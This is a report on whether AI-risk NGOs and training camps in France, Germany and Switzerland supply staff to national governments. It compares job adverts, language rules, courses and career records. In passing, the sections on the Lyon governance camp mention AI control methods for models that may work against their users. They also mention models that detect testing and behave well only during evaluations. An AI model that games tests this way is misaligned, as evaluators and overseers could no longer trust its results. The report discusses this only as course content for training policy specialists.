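CeSIA and Pour Demain are willing to hire a senior policy specialist who speaks only English. A German authority hiring for work on AI rules asked for very good German and a law degree. Someone could therefore become an expert at an NGO and still not qualify for a government policy job.

The comparison covers nine adverts from CeSIA, Pour Demain and two Berlin think tanks, and eight from public employers in Germany, most of them from 2025 or 2026. It includes none from INESIA's members, the BNetzA, the German digital ministry or the Swiss federal offices. None of the eight public posts clearly involves testing the most advanced models or making national AI policy. Web searches found no adverts from Kira, the DE-AISI or the BSI's AI unit, but all three may advertise only on their own websites.

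### What the NGOs ask for

Pour Demain wants excellent English from its programme lead and calls German and French "a plus". Applicants still have to state their level in all three languages on the application form, using the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery), so a German speaker may have an advantage. Experience matters more, as the lead must already have worked professionally on AI safety or governance and have managed teams. Applicants also have to state how many people they have managed and for how long. Swiss policy experience is useful but not essential, even though the job includes work on the Geneva summit.

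CeSIA's May 2026 recruitment post advertised three jobs. The head of communications and the assistant to the leadership team must be fluent in French, but the head of policy analysis needs no French. The head of policy analysis decides what CeSIA publishes on AI policy, writes private briefings for decision-makers, and manages a small team of analysts and fellows. CeSIA allows remote work from the EU or the UK, so this person could do the job from London.

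The programme lead and head of policy analysis jobs are not for beginners, so neither advert is evidence that the NGO behind it takes in newcomers to government, which is the first test of a feeder. The analysts and fellows under CeSIA's head of policy analysis are more likely to be early in their careers.

Kira would probably ask for good German, because its staff argue their case in the German press. Philip Fox, who co-wrote the article calling for a security institute, also works internationally. AIDAQ's speaker profile *Dr Philip Fox* describes him as Kira's European AI policy lead and an adviser to European governments.

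Adverts from similar Berlin organisations support this guess. In early 2026, interface advertised a post for an AI policy researcher that required residence in Germany, fluent English and German at B2, a level at which people can discuss their own field in detail. GPPi (2026), a think tank for international policy, preferred but did not require B2 German for a post that covers AI governance. It particularly encouraged applicants with science and engineering degrees because most of its staff come from political science and related fields.

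The language requirement seems to depend partly on the audience. For a Brussels post on online platforms, interface's *We're looking for a Policy Researcher in our Digital Public Sphere Programme* requires C1 English. A student assistant for AI and industrial policy needed C2 English and at least B1 in both German and French, according to the university job board Stellenticket TU Berlin. Interface set looser requirements when it advertised for a head of its AI programme under its former name, SNV. *Job Opening* accepted applicants of any nationality and any level of academic qualification, as long as they lived in the EU.

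The Berlin researcher would also have a financial reason to leave for government. The job pays 45,600 to 52,800 euros a year, while a federal post in pay group E13 starts at about 58,800 euros, so even a researcher at the top of the NGO's range would gain about 6,000 euros a year.

### What public employers ask for

The public job closest to an NGO analyst's work appeared on the job board Jobijoba in 2025. A German authority wanted someone to help train its staff in the legal rules on AI and to report on new regulation in Germany and abroad. Applicants needed a law degree, very good German and at least two years' work on the regulation of AI or cybersecurity. Two years on the AI Act at Kira would probably meet the last condition, but the 27-year-old analyst with a public policy degree could not apply because she has no law degree.

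Other vacancies concern the state's own use of AI. In another advert on Jobijoba, an authority under the interior ministry sought someone in the Munich area to turn AI regulations into technical requirements, on a contract until July 2028. The federal health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) wanted someone to introduce AI applications there, who could be promoted to pay group E15 and later head a unit. Neither job seems to require knowledge of severe AI risks.

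The BSI hires people of any nationality, but some may need to have lived in Germany for a time before they can pass the security check. Applicants must also have finished a degree by the time they start. A decision usually takes eight to ten weeks and the security check another three to four months, and the BSI signs the contract only once the applicant has passed. The total wait of about five to six months may be too long for someone whose NGO contract is about to end.

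The BSI also employs policy specialists. In 2026 it advertised a permanent E13 post in civil aviation. The successful candidate would bring the BSI's expertise into strategic decisions and represent the agency in national and international bodies. A similar post for AI would suit an NGO analyst much better than a job in model testing.

Publicly funded research centres are easier for English speakers to enter. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) advertised two AI research posts in English, both for two years on the federal pay scale and open to new graduates. *Scientific employee (f/m/x)* is about protecting AI-controlled robots from cyberattacks, and *Research Associate (f/m/x)* is about human involvement in AI systems. CISPA, the cybersecurity centre in Saarbrücken, also has an English advert on the federal careers portal. MLSEC (2026), at a Berlin university, sought a researcher to develop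 safeguards for language models and accepted either German or English at the start if the applicant was willing to learn the other. That job would suit an engineer from CeSIA's BELLS project, but it is not in a ministry or agency.

The table gives the requirements known for the posts most useful to the comparison. A dash means that no requirement is known.

| Employer and post | Language | Degree | Experience | Nationality or residence |
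|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Demain, programme lead | Excellent English; German and French a plus | — | AI safety or governance; team management | Brussels or Bern preferred |
| CeSIA, head of policy analysis | French not needed | — | Management; analysis of AI policy or safety preferred | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK |
| CeSIA, communications and operations | Fluent French and English | — | — | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK |
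| interface, AI policy researcher | Fluent English; German B2 | Several fields welcome | AI technology, markets and policy | Must live in Germany |
| GPPi, research post | Excellent English; German B2 preferred | Science and engineering especially welcome | Internship or work experience a plus | — |
| German authority, AI governance (Jobijoba) | Very good German | Law | Two years in AI or cyber regulation | — |
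| BSI, posts in general | — | Completed degree | Relevant experience can raise starting pay | Any, subject to security check |
| DLR, AI research | Advert in English | — | Open to graduates | — |
| MLSEC, language model security | Good German or English | Master's in computer science or similar | Software testing methods | — |

Language is one obstacle and degree requirements are another. CeSIA and Pour Demain can hire someone with a strong record but no formal qualification, whereas the BSI cannot.

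### Language shares in the Swiss administration

Switzerland publishes detailed language rules for its federal staff, which partly make up for the missing Swiss adverts. The Languages Ordinance (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, *Verordnung über die Landessprachen und die Verständigung zwischen den Sprachgemeinschaften*, 2010) sets target ranges for each administrative unit. Before a revision in 2014, each target was a single number rather than a range. *Mehrsprachigkeit in der Bundesverwaltung* (2015) lists these earlier targets.

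| First language | Earlier target | Target band since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 70% | 68.5–70.5% |
| French | 22% | 21.5–23.5% |
| Italian | 7% | 6.5–8.5% |
| Romansh | 1% | 0.5–1.0% |

The bands are goals rather than quotas, and the shares of the three smaller languages may exceed them. Employers must consider and interview applicants from every language community who meet the objective criteria. If two finalists are equally qualified, the one whose community is under-represented in that office has priority. For example, if OFCOM had too few Italian speakers, it would choose an Italian speaker over an equally qualified German speaker, but not over a better-qualified one.

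Swiss federal offices must advertise vacancies in German, French and Italian, according to a Federal Administration monitoring form. Under the federal instructions on multilingualism (*Mehrsprachigkeitsweisungen*), an office must also state in its adverts if a language community is under-represented among its staff. For 2019 to 2023, the foreign ministry planned to include someone at interviews who spoke the candidate's first language, according to a Federal Administration list of measures.

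These rules modestly affect who gets hired. According to Bundesverwaltung statistics, the German-speaking share of federal staff fell from 72.6% in 2008 to 70.8% in 2018, while the French-speaking share rose from 20.4% to 22.1%. By 2024 the administration met every target overall, but some offices and management levels did not (Bundesverwaltung, 2025). The count includes staff of all nationalities, according to the Bundesverwaltung notes on method, so an analyst from Paris would add to the French-speaking share as much as one from Lausanne.

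Swiss federal employees may work in German, French or Italian unless there are important reasons against it. They must also know a second official language, which cannot be English, as well as their job requires. Staff in the middle grades, pay classes 24 to 29, need good active knowledge of that second language. Managers and everyone in the higher grades must also understand a third official language.

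Many staff do not meet the language requirements. In the department that includes OFCOM, 66.2% of staff in classes 24 to 29 without a leadership role and 41.5% of those with a leadership role met them in 2022. If a new recruit at these levels lacks the required languages, the employer has a year to take steps such as arranging a course. A weak second language is a disadvantage but need not rule a candidate out.

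Bundesverwaltung finds that German speakers can use their own language with colleagues almost everywhere, while Italian speakers mostly cannot. A Pour Demain analyst who speaks only German and English could therefore do the daily work more easily than one who speaks only Italian and English. Someone Pour Demain hired for their English alone would have trouble.

### "Safety" and "security"

English distinguishes AI safety (preventing accidents and loss of control) from AI security (preventing attacks and misuse). When CeSIA announced its creation in English, it explained that "safety" usually translates into French as "sécurité" and "security" as "sûreté". It therefore translates its own name, Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, as French Center for AI Safety.

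French public bodies do not follow CeSIA's rule consistently. INESIA's name also contains "sécurité", but Wählisch translates the name as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The word also appears in the name of ANSSI, which works on cybersecurity. In the nuclear industry, "sûreté" means preventing accidents, which in English is "safety". An English-speaking analyst who relied on the rule could mistake a plan to protect AI systems from hackers for a plan to keep them under control.

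German uses one word, "Sicherheit", for both safety and security. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision to create a "Sicherheitsinstitut" and called the same body the "AI Security Institute". In the Lobbyregister, the German AI Association demanded an "AI Safety Institut". Fox and Leicht call institutes abroad "KI-Sicherheitsinstitute" but want an "AI Security Institute" for Germany. German writers borrow the English term when the difference matters to them, and their choice of term suggests which mandate they prefer.

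"Sicherheit" can mean safety or security, and this ambiguity also affects job applications. An NGO analyst who offers experience in "KI-Sicherheit" may mean research on loss of control, while Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) may expect someone who can secure a model against attackers. The BSI has a unit for "Sicherheit in der Künstlichen Intelligenz", where the word means security because the unit's task is to protect AI systems. Zimmer, who has a doctorate in mathematics, joined the BSI in 2017 and began building the unit in 2021. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung*, he warns that attackers can use language models to imitate a person's writing style.

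Drafting is harder still. The DE-AISI divides security and safety between the BSI and the BNetzA, but "Sicherheitsrisiko" can mean either a security risk or a safety risk, so a German text that assigns a task to one of the agencies must describe the risk itself. A translator can write grammatical German, but the official responsible for the text has to notice the ambiguity, which requires good German as well as knowledge of AI.

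### Can expertise hired in English reach the state?

Few people know much about severe AI risks, and an NGO that insisted on French or German would turn many of them away. Supporters of hiring in English can therefore argue that NGOs build expertise that governments cannot recruit directly. CeSIA can look for its head of policy analysis across the EU and the UK, while a French ministry needs someone who can write and negotiate in French.

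Governments can recruit some of these people. In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the industry association Bitkom points out that Britain hired leading researchers, including some from AI companies, within the first eleven weeks. Bitkom wants the DE-AISI to give absolute priority to recruiting international technical talent. It also asks for at least 100 million euros for the first two years, which the government should release only as the institute hires such people. Britain had the advantage of working in English, but the adverts from DLR and CISPA show that German public research centres already recruit in English.

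The claim is more convincing for policy posts in ministries. But an NGO may hire an excellent English-speaking analyst who does not speak the ministry's working language, and the ministry still cannot hire that analyst unless they learn it in the meantime.

Sceptics reply that such staff write the analysis while native speakers deal with officials. CeSIA's adverts partly support this, since they require French for press relations but not for policy analysis. The different language requirements for interface's posts in Berlin and Brussels also suggest that employers choose languages to suit the people their staff will meet. However, CeSIA's head of policy analysis also writes briefings for decision-makers, and CeSIA does not say who presents them to French officials. CeSIA also works with the EU, the UN and the OECD, which gives this person plenty to do in English. At Kira, Fox seems to both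 write analysis and deal with officials.

If the sceptics are right about CeSIA, the English-speaking experts have the knowledge a ministry needs, while their French-speaking colleagues have the contacts. The most likely recruit for a French ministry would be a junior analyst who speaks French and learned the subject from an English-speaking manager. Hiring in English could therefore help the state indirectly, but only if the manager makes time to train the analyst and the analyst later wants a government job.

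## What the organisations teach and how many people they can train

Of the three NGOs, only CeSIA teaches outsiders. It runs a university course and publishes a textbook, and its director founded the ML4Good training camps. Kira and Pour Demain appear to train only their own staff, on the job. All three are so small that their staff would probably supply national governments with fewer than one recruit a year, so any larger flow would have to come from students.

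### The course at ENS Paris-Saclay

CeSIA's main course is the Turing Seminar, an introduction to the safety of general-purpose AI. Segerie has taught it since 2022 in the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. CeSIA has posted recordings in French on YouTube. CeSIA claims that most French AI talent goes through the MVA, but it does not say how many students take the seminar each year.

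The teaching at ENS Ulm may be much smaller. CeSIA describes it as an accredited course, while Segerie's website describes a single day of lectures on technical AI safety. That day may have come before a longer course, but regular teaching is better documented at Paris-Saclay.

CeSIA has been turning the course into its textbook, which gives some idea of the balance of subjects. At a half-day tutorial in Paris that drew on the first chapters, CeSIA spent 30 minutes on risks, 30 on solutions and 15 on governance. MVA students already learn to build machine learning models, and the seminar teaches them how advanced models can fail. That knowledge would be more useful at Inria or PEReN than in an office that drafts rules.

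### The ML4Good camps

ML4Good began in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, the association CeSIA grew out of. It is now a separate organisation, so CeSIA deserves only part of the credit for ML4Good's graduates. The first camps lasted ten days, and those in 2026 last eight. According to ML4Good (2026), each camp takes about 20 people, is taught in English and is free, including meals and accommodation. A typical round attracts 130 to 150 applications.

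ML4Good's technical camps combine lectures with programming in pairs. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's account, reports 25 participants and five teaching assistants. In July 2025, ML4Good started a second type of camp, on governance, which required no technical knowledge. The planned workshops covered governance frameworks, policy analysis, public speaking and career advice.

In *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, a project manager with no background in machine learning describes the May 2026 governance camp in Lyon. The technical sessions explained how developers train language models and how evaluators test them. They also covered AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it may be working against its users. The policy sessions covered the AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and state laws in California and New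 York. Participants spent the last day and a half on their own projects, and the project manager used the time to apply for fellowships and start writing the experience report.

The account includes no session on how a bill passes through a French, German or Swiss ministry. It is one person's summary and could easily have left one out, but a camp for people from all over Europe has little reason to teach one country's procedures in detail.

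ML4Good scheduled seven camps in Europe for 2026, three in spring and four in autumn. At 20 people each, the camps have about 140 places, 60 of them on the governance track. Three of the four autumn camps are in France. Segerie's website lists two earlier camps in Switzerland, but the 2026 announcements do not mention the country.

The camps depend on philanthropic money. Good Ventures reports a grant to ML4Good of £709,496 over two years, which the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended. At an average cost of about 30,000 euros per camp, the grant would pay for more than 20 camps if ML4Good spent all of it on camps.

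### The textbook and the fellows

The *AI Safety Atlas*, by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), is an open textbook. They explained on Manifund that AI safety courses relied on scattered blog posts and research papers, which made it hard to learn the subject coherently. Anyone can use the book to start a course, and CeSIA offers certificates that carry its name. Participants usually have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the book and submit a project. A certificate may show a recruiter that an applicant is serious, but it cannot replace the law degree or master's degree that some German posts require.

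CeSIA's *Impact* reports that the Atlas has directly reached more than 1,000 students worldwide. It also gives 7,300 independent readers a year, a projection from web traffic. Neither number is much help in estimating how many potential recruits live in France, Germany or Switzerland. The 1,000 students also cannot be added to the ML4Good graduates, because the camps use the Atlas too and some people may be counted twice.

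CeSIA also has policy fellows, who work under its head of policy analysis. If they help write the head's private briefings for decision-makers, they get better practice for a ministry job than they would from any of the courses. CeSIA's May 2026 recruitment post does not include the number of fellows or the length of the fellowship.

### Learning on the job at Kira and Pour Demain

Kira's entry in the lobby register mentions workshops but no course or fellowship. Pour Demain's two adverts from 2026 do not mention a training programme either.

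The work itself can still be good preparation. In September 2025 Kira answered a digital ministry consultation on Germany's data centre strategy with a 31-page study, according to its entry in the Bundestag's register. Kira estimated future demand for computing capacity and proposed faster permits, better IT security and a clearer concentration of political responsibility. It sent the study to members of parliament and six federal offices. Writing it meant turning a technical forecast into proposals that several ministries could use, which is much of what a policy officer does.

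Pour Demain offers similar practice in Brussels. The tasks in Pour Demain Europe's August 2026 advert, *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, include writing policy briefs, answering consultations and meeting officials from the EU's AI Office. But applicants must already have professional experience in AI safety or governance, so the job develops specialists rather than training beginners. Pour Demain leaves about 90% of operational decisions to the person doing the work. That teaches independence, but someone who moved from there to a ministry would have to get used to several superiors correcting each draft.

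### How the teaching compares with ministry work

The ratings in the last column are judgements based on the course descriptions and adverts.

| Ministry task | Courses and camps | Work at an NGO | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting briefs | Some policy analysis and communication practice | Regular writing for decision-makers | Most of it |
| Legislative procedure | Overview of the AI Act and some American laws | Mainly EU procedure and consultations | Some; national procedure is missing |
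| Coordination between ministries | None described | Work with other NGOs; papers sent to several ministries | Little |
| Technical evaluation | Basic concepts; more depth for MVA students | Mainly CeSIA's engineers and Pour Demain's research track | A lot for engineers, background knowledge for others |

Drafting carries over best to government work because in both jobs the writer has to explain a technical subject to a busy person and recommend something feasible. But an NGO analyst writes to support a position the organisation has chosen, whereas an official may have to present an option fairly and then carry out a decision to reject it.

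Coordination is the hardest skill to learn from outside government. A German ministry that drafts a bill must consult the other ministries concerned before the cabinet can approve it, and any of them can hold it up. Pour Demain gained experience in agreeing on a text when it coordinated civil society groups during work on the EU's code of practice. But those groups had similar aims and could decline to sign, while an official often has to reach agreement with colleagues whose minister wants something else. The best-prepared analysts may be those who have already worked in government. *Charles Martinet* notes that CeSIA's head of policy had been a summer fellow at France's economy ministry.

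The courses teach people to read test results critically, a skill few generalist officials have. The Lyon camp covered models that recognise when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave well only during the test, so an official who didn't know about the problem could take a good result as proof of safety. A week is enough to learn to ask whether a model is behaving this way, but finding out takes an engineer, and the Lyon participant makes clear that the camp does not produce researchers.

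The courses therefore pass the second test of a feeder mainly for people who already have a suitable degree or profession. A lawyer who attends a governance camp could become a better candidate for a post on AI rules, but someone with no legal, technical or policy background would still lack most of what the ministry wants.

### Staff numbers and budgets

| Organisation | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
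|---|---|---|
| CeSIA | 8 employees and 3 freelancers before the February 2025 summit | Team of 7 in 2026; three jobs advertised in May |
| Kira | 1.20 full-time equivalents in advocacy in 2024 | 2.25 in 2025 |
| Pour Demain, AI team | 4 to 5 staff plus consultants in the advert for a spring 2026 start | Hiring advisers in August 2026; no new total |

Kira's figures cover only advocacy, so they exclude anyone who does only research or administration. Donations to Kira rose from 140,001–150,000 euros in 2024, according to the earlier filing with the Bundestag, to 170,001–180,000 euros in 2025. The GTR Foundation gave about two thirds of the 2025 total. If it stopped donating, Kira might have to lay off staff, some of whom might then look for government jobs.

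Kira's spending on advocacy rose faster, from 40,001–50,000 euros to 110,001–120,000 euros in 2025. That is about 49,000 to 53,000 euros per full-time equivalent, less than the starting pay of about 58,800 euros in pay group E13. If Kira's figure covers the full cost of employing these people, most of them would earn more in a ministry.

### How many placements the staff could supply

CeSIA's 7 people, Kira's 3 registered lobbyists and Pour Demain's AI team of 5 make about 15 staff. Suppose a quarter of them leave each year and a fifth of the leavers join a national government:

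15 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.75 placements a year

That is one placement every 16 months across all three countries, or one every four years in each country if they are spread evenly. Nobody has published the real rates, so this calculation is only an illustration. The next table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Case | Staff | Share leaving each year | Share of leavers joining a national government | Placements a year |
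|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few moves | 15 | 15% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Starting case | 15 | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Larger teams | 20 | 25% | 20% | 1 |
| Larger teams, many moves | 20 | 35% | 40% | 2.8 |

Even the last case gives slightly less than one placement a year per country, and its assumptions are generous. Each year, 7 of 20 people would have to leave, and nearly 3 of them would have to choose a national ministry or agency over the AI Office, a university, an AI company or another NGO. If a quarter of the present 15 staff left each year, 80% of those leaving would have to join national governments to give each country one recruit a year.

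Hiring more staff would increase placements only slowly. CeSIA's three advertised jobs and a few new advisers at Pour Demain could bring the total close to 20 employees, but in the starting case five more employees add only one placement every four years. New staff also tend to stay for a while before they leave.

If moves from NGOs into government happened at random, at an average rate of 0.75 a year, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in two years. Two years without a move would therefore be weak evidence that NGO staff cannot get government jobs.

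### Why course graduates could matter more

The camps train many more people than the NGOs employ. If half of the 140 European places in 2026 go to people living in France, Germany or Switzerland, about 70 people a year from these countries complete a camp. The half is a guess, because ML4Good does not publish the share. Only 1.1% of these 70 people would have to enter national government to match the 0.75 placements in the starting case. If 3% did, the camps would supply about two recruits a year, and students from the Turing Seminar would add to that.

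Students also have more routes into the state. An MVA student can still sit an examination for a technical corps, apply for a first job at Inria or take a doctorate before joining the state. A policy analyst in their thirties is more likely to depend on a vacancy that fits their experience. The camps have less of this advantage than the university course, since ML4Good said in early 2026 that it especially wanted professionals who could soon contribute directly to AI safety.

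Segerie claims hundreds of moves into AI safety careers and counts more than 20 repeats of the camp. Twenty camps of 20 to 25 people would have trained 400 to 500 participants. Even 200 career changes among them would be a success rate of 40% to 50%, which is very high for a course of eight to ten days. The claim is easier to believe if it includes university students and people who were already entering the field.

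Programmes that train more people also have a weaker link to the jobs those people later take. A CeSIA analyst spends years on AI policy, while a camp participant spends eight days on it. Camp selection also favours people who already want to work in the field. The Lyon participant had already read widely about AI safety and planned to apply next for the Talos Fellowship, a programme for EU AI policy. If that led to a public post, it would most likely be in Brussels, and the fellowship would deserve more credit than the camp.

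## Where staff and course graduates have gone

Public career records for 20 people from CeSIA, Kira and Pour Demain show one move into government, to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, and none into a French, German or Swiss ministry or agency. But for ten of the 20, it is unknown whether they have left and, if so, where they went.

### Twenty careers

Thirteen of the 20 are the starting members named in CeSIA's launch announcement. Another is Alexandre Variengien, a co-founder listed there only as a collaborator, and three are the lobbyists in Kira's register entry. The remaining three worked for Pour Demain: David Marti; Abra Ganz, head of AI policy (Tech Policy Press, *Abra Ganz*); and Jimmy Farrell, co-lead on EU AI policy (Farrell and Emborg, 2024, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The count omits Pour Demain's former staff, so it is little guide to who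 leaves that organisation.

| Next post after the NGO | CeSIA | Kira | Pour Demain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ministry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National agency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National parliament | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU institution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| International body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other NGO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None; still at the NGO in the latest profile | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
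| Unknown | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The zeros for national government are based on only two people whose next post is known. Even if half of all leavers joined a national government, there would be a one in four chance that two leavers both went elsewhere. Some of the eight who appear to have stayed may have left since. Segerie's CV and Kira's register entry date from 2026, but Farrell's profile dates from August 2025 and several others are undated.

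All ten people in the "unknown" row could now work for a ministry, but the real number is probably much lower. CeSIA had a team of seven in 2026, so about five of the ten may still work there. At least two of the 13 starting members were also neither employees nor freelancers, since CeSIA counted only eight employees and three freelancers at the time.

Searches for two of the ten, CeSIA's head of strategy and a research engineer, found no later post. Five others, including the chief operating officer and the scientific director, remain untraced. There are partial leads for the other three:

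- Jonathan Claybrough was a software engineer before he moved into AI safety research and education, according to FOSDEM's *Jonathan Claybrough* (2024). His next post is unknown.
- Jared Perlo worked on the policy team of J-PAL, a poverty research centre at MIT. Tech Policy Press' *Jared Perlo* describes him as a CeSIA analyst who also held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. A reporter of the same name covers AI for NBC News, according to an unofficial copy of the broadcaster's site, NBC News Clone's *Jared Perlo*, but nothing confirms that he is the same person.
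- A Jérôme Barbier heads work on outer space, digital and economic affairs at the Paris Peace Forum, according to RUSI's *Jérôme Barbier*. If he is CeSIA's former analyst, he may have held this job before or after his time there.

None of these leads points to a ministry, and neither does the one confirmed move to another NGO. Su Cizem, a policy analyst at CeSIA when it launched, is now a visiting analyst in London, according to The Future Society's *Su Cizem*. She has also worked at the think tank IAPS and specialises in international red lines for AI, according to Into AI Safety's *Su Cizem*. CeSIA also campaigns for such red lines, so she could keep working on them without joining a government.

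CeSIA's network may make moves like hers more likely. At its launch, CeSIA had five board members and three outside advisers. Six of the eight represented other non-profits or AI safety groups, two worked at the companies LightOn and Anthropic, and none represented a national government. An analyst who asked them about job openings would probably have heard first about posts at NGOs and companies.

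### From CeSIA to the EU's AI Office

Variengien worked at CeSIA from December 2023 to July 2024 and led BELLS, its benchmark for safeguards. In October 2024 he joined the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office as a technology specialist. There, by his own account in *Alexandre Variengien*, he helped prepare to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risks. He left in May 2025 for a research fellowship in San Francisco. He now works in Tallinn on AI tools that help online communities reason better.

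These dates come from a copy of his personal website on another host. OECD's *Alexandre Variengien* confirms that he co-founded CeSIA and was its head of research. An older version of the site gives the same account of his earlier jobs as the newer one but ends before the Brussels post, and a search found no Commission page confirming that post. There is no particular reason to doubt his account.

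His move passes the first test of a feeder, because he had not worked in government before. It is doubtful whether it passes the second, because he brought most of his expertise to CeSIA rather than gaining it there. Before CeSIA existed, he had researched the inner workings of language models at Redwood Research in Berkeley, where he also led a team of ten residents. He then wrote his master's thesis at Conjecture, an AI company in London. Working on BELLS did give him experience in testing safeguards that was relevant to the AI Office.

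His case fails the third test because the AI Office is not a national employer. The fourth is hard to judge because leading BELLS may have helped him get the job, but he had already published research on language models and might have got it anyway. His case is therefore good evidence that someone from a national AI risk NGO can enter public service, but much weaker evidence that the NGO prepared him for it.

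Variengien is not among CeSIA's 13 starting members, so counting only those members would have missed him. Others who worked at CeSIA briefly, or joined after the launch, may be missing for the same reason.

The AI Office is an obvious destination for specialists like him. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. National governments divide similar work among many ministries and agencies, so a specialist may wait a long time for a suitable vacancy.

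Sabrina Küspert's career also led from a national capital to Brussels. She was a fellow at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now called interface, then negotiated the AI Act for the European Commission as a seconded expert, and is now a policy officer at the AI Office, according to Bennett School of Public Policy's *Sabrina Küspert*. She had also been a consultant at Boston Consulting Group and a researcher at Oxford, so her time at the think tank only partly explains her move to the Commission. Two careers are too few to establish a rate, but in both the government employer was European rather than national.

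### From the state to the NGOs

More moves are documented in the opposite direction. Three of the 20 people had worked for a national government or parliament before they joined their NGO. Marti came from the Swiss environment office, and Leicht worked for a member of the Bundestag until 2022. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, worked in the international digital policy unit of the French economy ministry, according to his Oxford profile, *Charles Martinet*. The Deutscher Bundestag register entry lists no earlier post for Leicht's colleagues Philip Fox and Daniel Privitera.

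Martinet's case is the most relevant because he had already worked on digital policy for the state. He also worked in the secretariat of the European Parliament's directorate-general for external policies. His OECD profile, *Charles Martinet*, could mean that he was a summer fellow at the ministry, but the Oxford profile links that fellowship to GovAI. Neither profile gives his rank at the ministry or how long he worked there. If he returned to the ministry, his move would fail the first test of a feeder.

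Segerie writes in *Charbel-Raphaël Segerie* that he worked on brain imaging in 2021 as a research intern at Inria, a public body that now belongs to INESIA. The internship had little to do with AI risk, so it is not a clear case of the state training someone for CeSIA.

Similar organisations have recruited in the same way. Tom David, who runs the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in France, used to work at the research centre of the Gendarmerie, France's military police force, and in a prefect's cabinet. He later became a policy officer at Institut Montaigne, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*. Chloé Touzet, head of policy at SaferAI, was previously a researcher at the OECD, according to the OECD's *Chloé Touzet*.

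Part of this imbalance comes from what organisations publish about their staff. An NGO gains credibility by mentioning that an analyst once worked in a ministry, whereas a ministry need not name its junior officials. Three moves from government to the NGOs and none in the other direction therefore show that the NGOs benefit from government experience, but they do not measure the balance between the two directions.

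### Working with governments from outside

Some NGO staff work for public bodies without leaving their organisation. Privitera of Kira advised the chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI. The report's secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, so the role gave him contact with the kind of institute that Kira wanted Germany to build. He has remained at Kira, though the experience could count in his favour if he applied to the DE-AISI.

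France and Germany chose other people to represent them in the same project. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names Guillaume Avrin of the French government's AI coordination office for France, and Antonio Krüger of the research centre DFKI for Germany. Both governments had a public official or an established scientist available, so neither needed an NGO for this role.

Segerie's official roles are mostly European or international too, including his work for the AI Office and the OECD. He has spoken twice at the French Senate, once before the minister for AI, which gives him some standing in national politics. He convened a workshop on red lines in Delhi in February 2026 with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO, but he mentions none from France, Germany or Switzerland.

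French ministries can use think tank researchers part-time. In 2024, Charles Thibout was both an associate researcher at IRIS, a French institute for international relations, and an outside adviser to the foreign ministry's planning staff (Thibout 2024, *Charles Thibout*). A ministry could bring in someone from CeSIA on similar terms, but this would not count as a placement.

### The claim about hundreds of careers

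Segerie's statement that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good is the largest claim about course graduates. He names six places where they now work:

| Employer | Type |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU institution |
| LawZero | Non-profit research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio |
| Mistral | French AI company |
| MATS Research | Non-profit that trains AI safety researchers |
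| GPAI Policy Lab | French non-profit |
| Seldon Lab | Private organisation that supports AI safety start-ups |

None of the six is a national government. makesense's job-board profile *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab* confirms that the GPAI Policy Lab is a non-profit. It could be mistaken for a government body because "GPAI" also stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. A graduate who joins the Lab moves from one French AI risk organisation to another.

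The AI Office is the only public employer on the list. Segerie writes that graduates "now" work there, but Variengien left in May 2025. So if the CV is up to date, at least one other person with links to CeSIA or ML4Good has worked at the office. That would strengthen the case that CeSIA and ML4Good supply staff to Brussels, although Segerie does not name the person or say how much training they received.

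He gives no list of graduates, survey or outside check to support the figure of hundreds. He also does not define an AI safety career, so a permanent job at Mistral, a three-month fellowship and a doctorate could all count. Jeanne Salle, one of CeSIA's collaborators at its launch, is now a doctoral student in a research group in Tübingen, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*. Her position is clearly part of a career in AI safety, but it is not a job in a ministry.

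ML4Good's 98% recommendation rate measures participants' satisfaction but not where they went to work. To support the larger claim, ML4Good could publish how many graduates it was able to contact, where they worked before the camp and where they worked a year later. For example, if it contacted 300 of 500 graduates and found 60 in new AI safety jobs, readers would also know that the outcomes of the other 200 were unknown. A separate figure for jobs in national governments would show whether any graduates go on to work there.

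CeSIA has given more detail about graduates and volunteers who strengthen the AI safety movement itself. During a camp in Brazil in July 2024, the organisers started or revived four AI safety groups in Latin America. The founders told donors on Manifund that their teaching and events helped them recruit volunteers, of whom they had more than 15. The courses do supply people to organisations, but the documented cases are mostly NGOs and student groups.

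### The backgrounds of people already in government

If the NGOs supplied many officials, some should appear in the biographies that public bodies publish. ANSSI, a member of INESIA, gives the backgrounds of nine leaders. Seven had previously worked for the state, the armed forces, a diplomatic service or the European Parliament. Vincent Strubel, the director general, joined ANSSI's predecessor in 2005 and has spent his career in state cybersecurity. His deputy is an army engineer.

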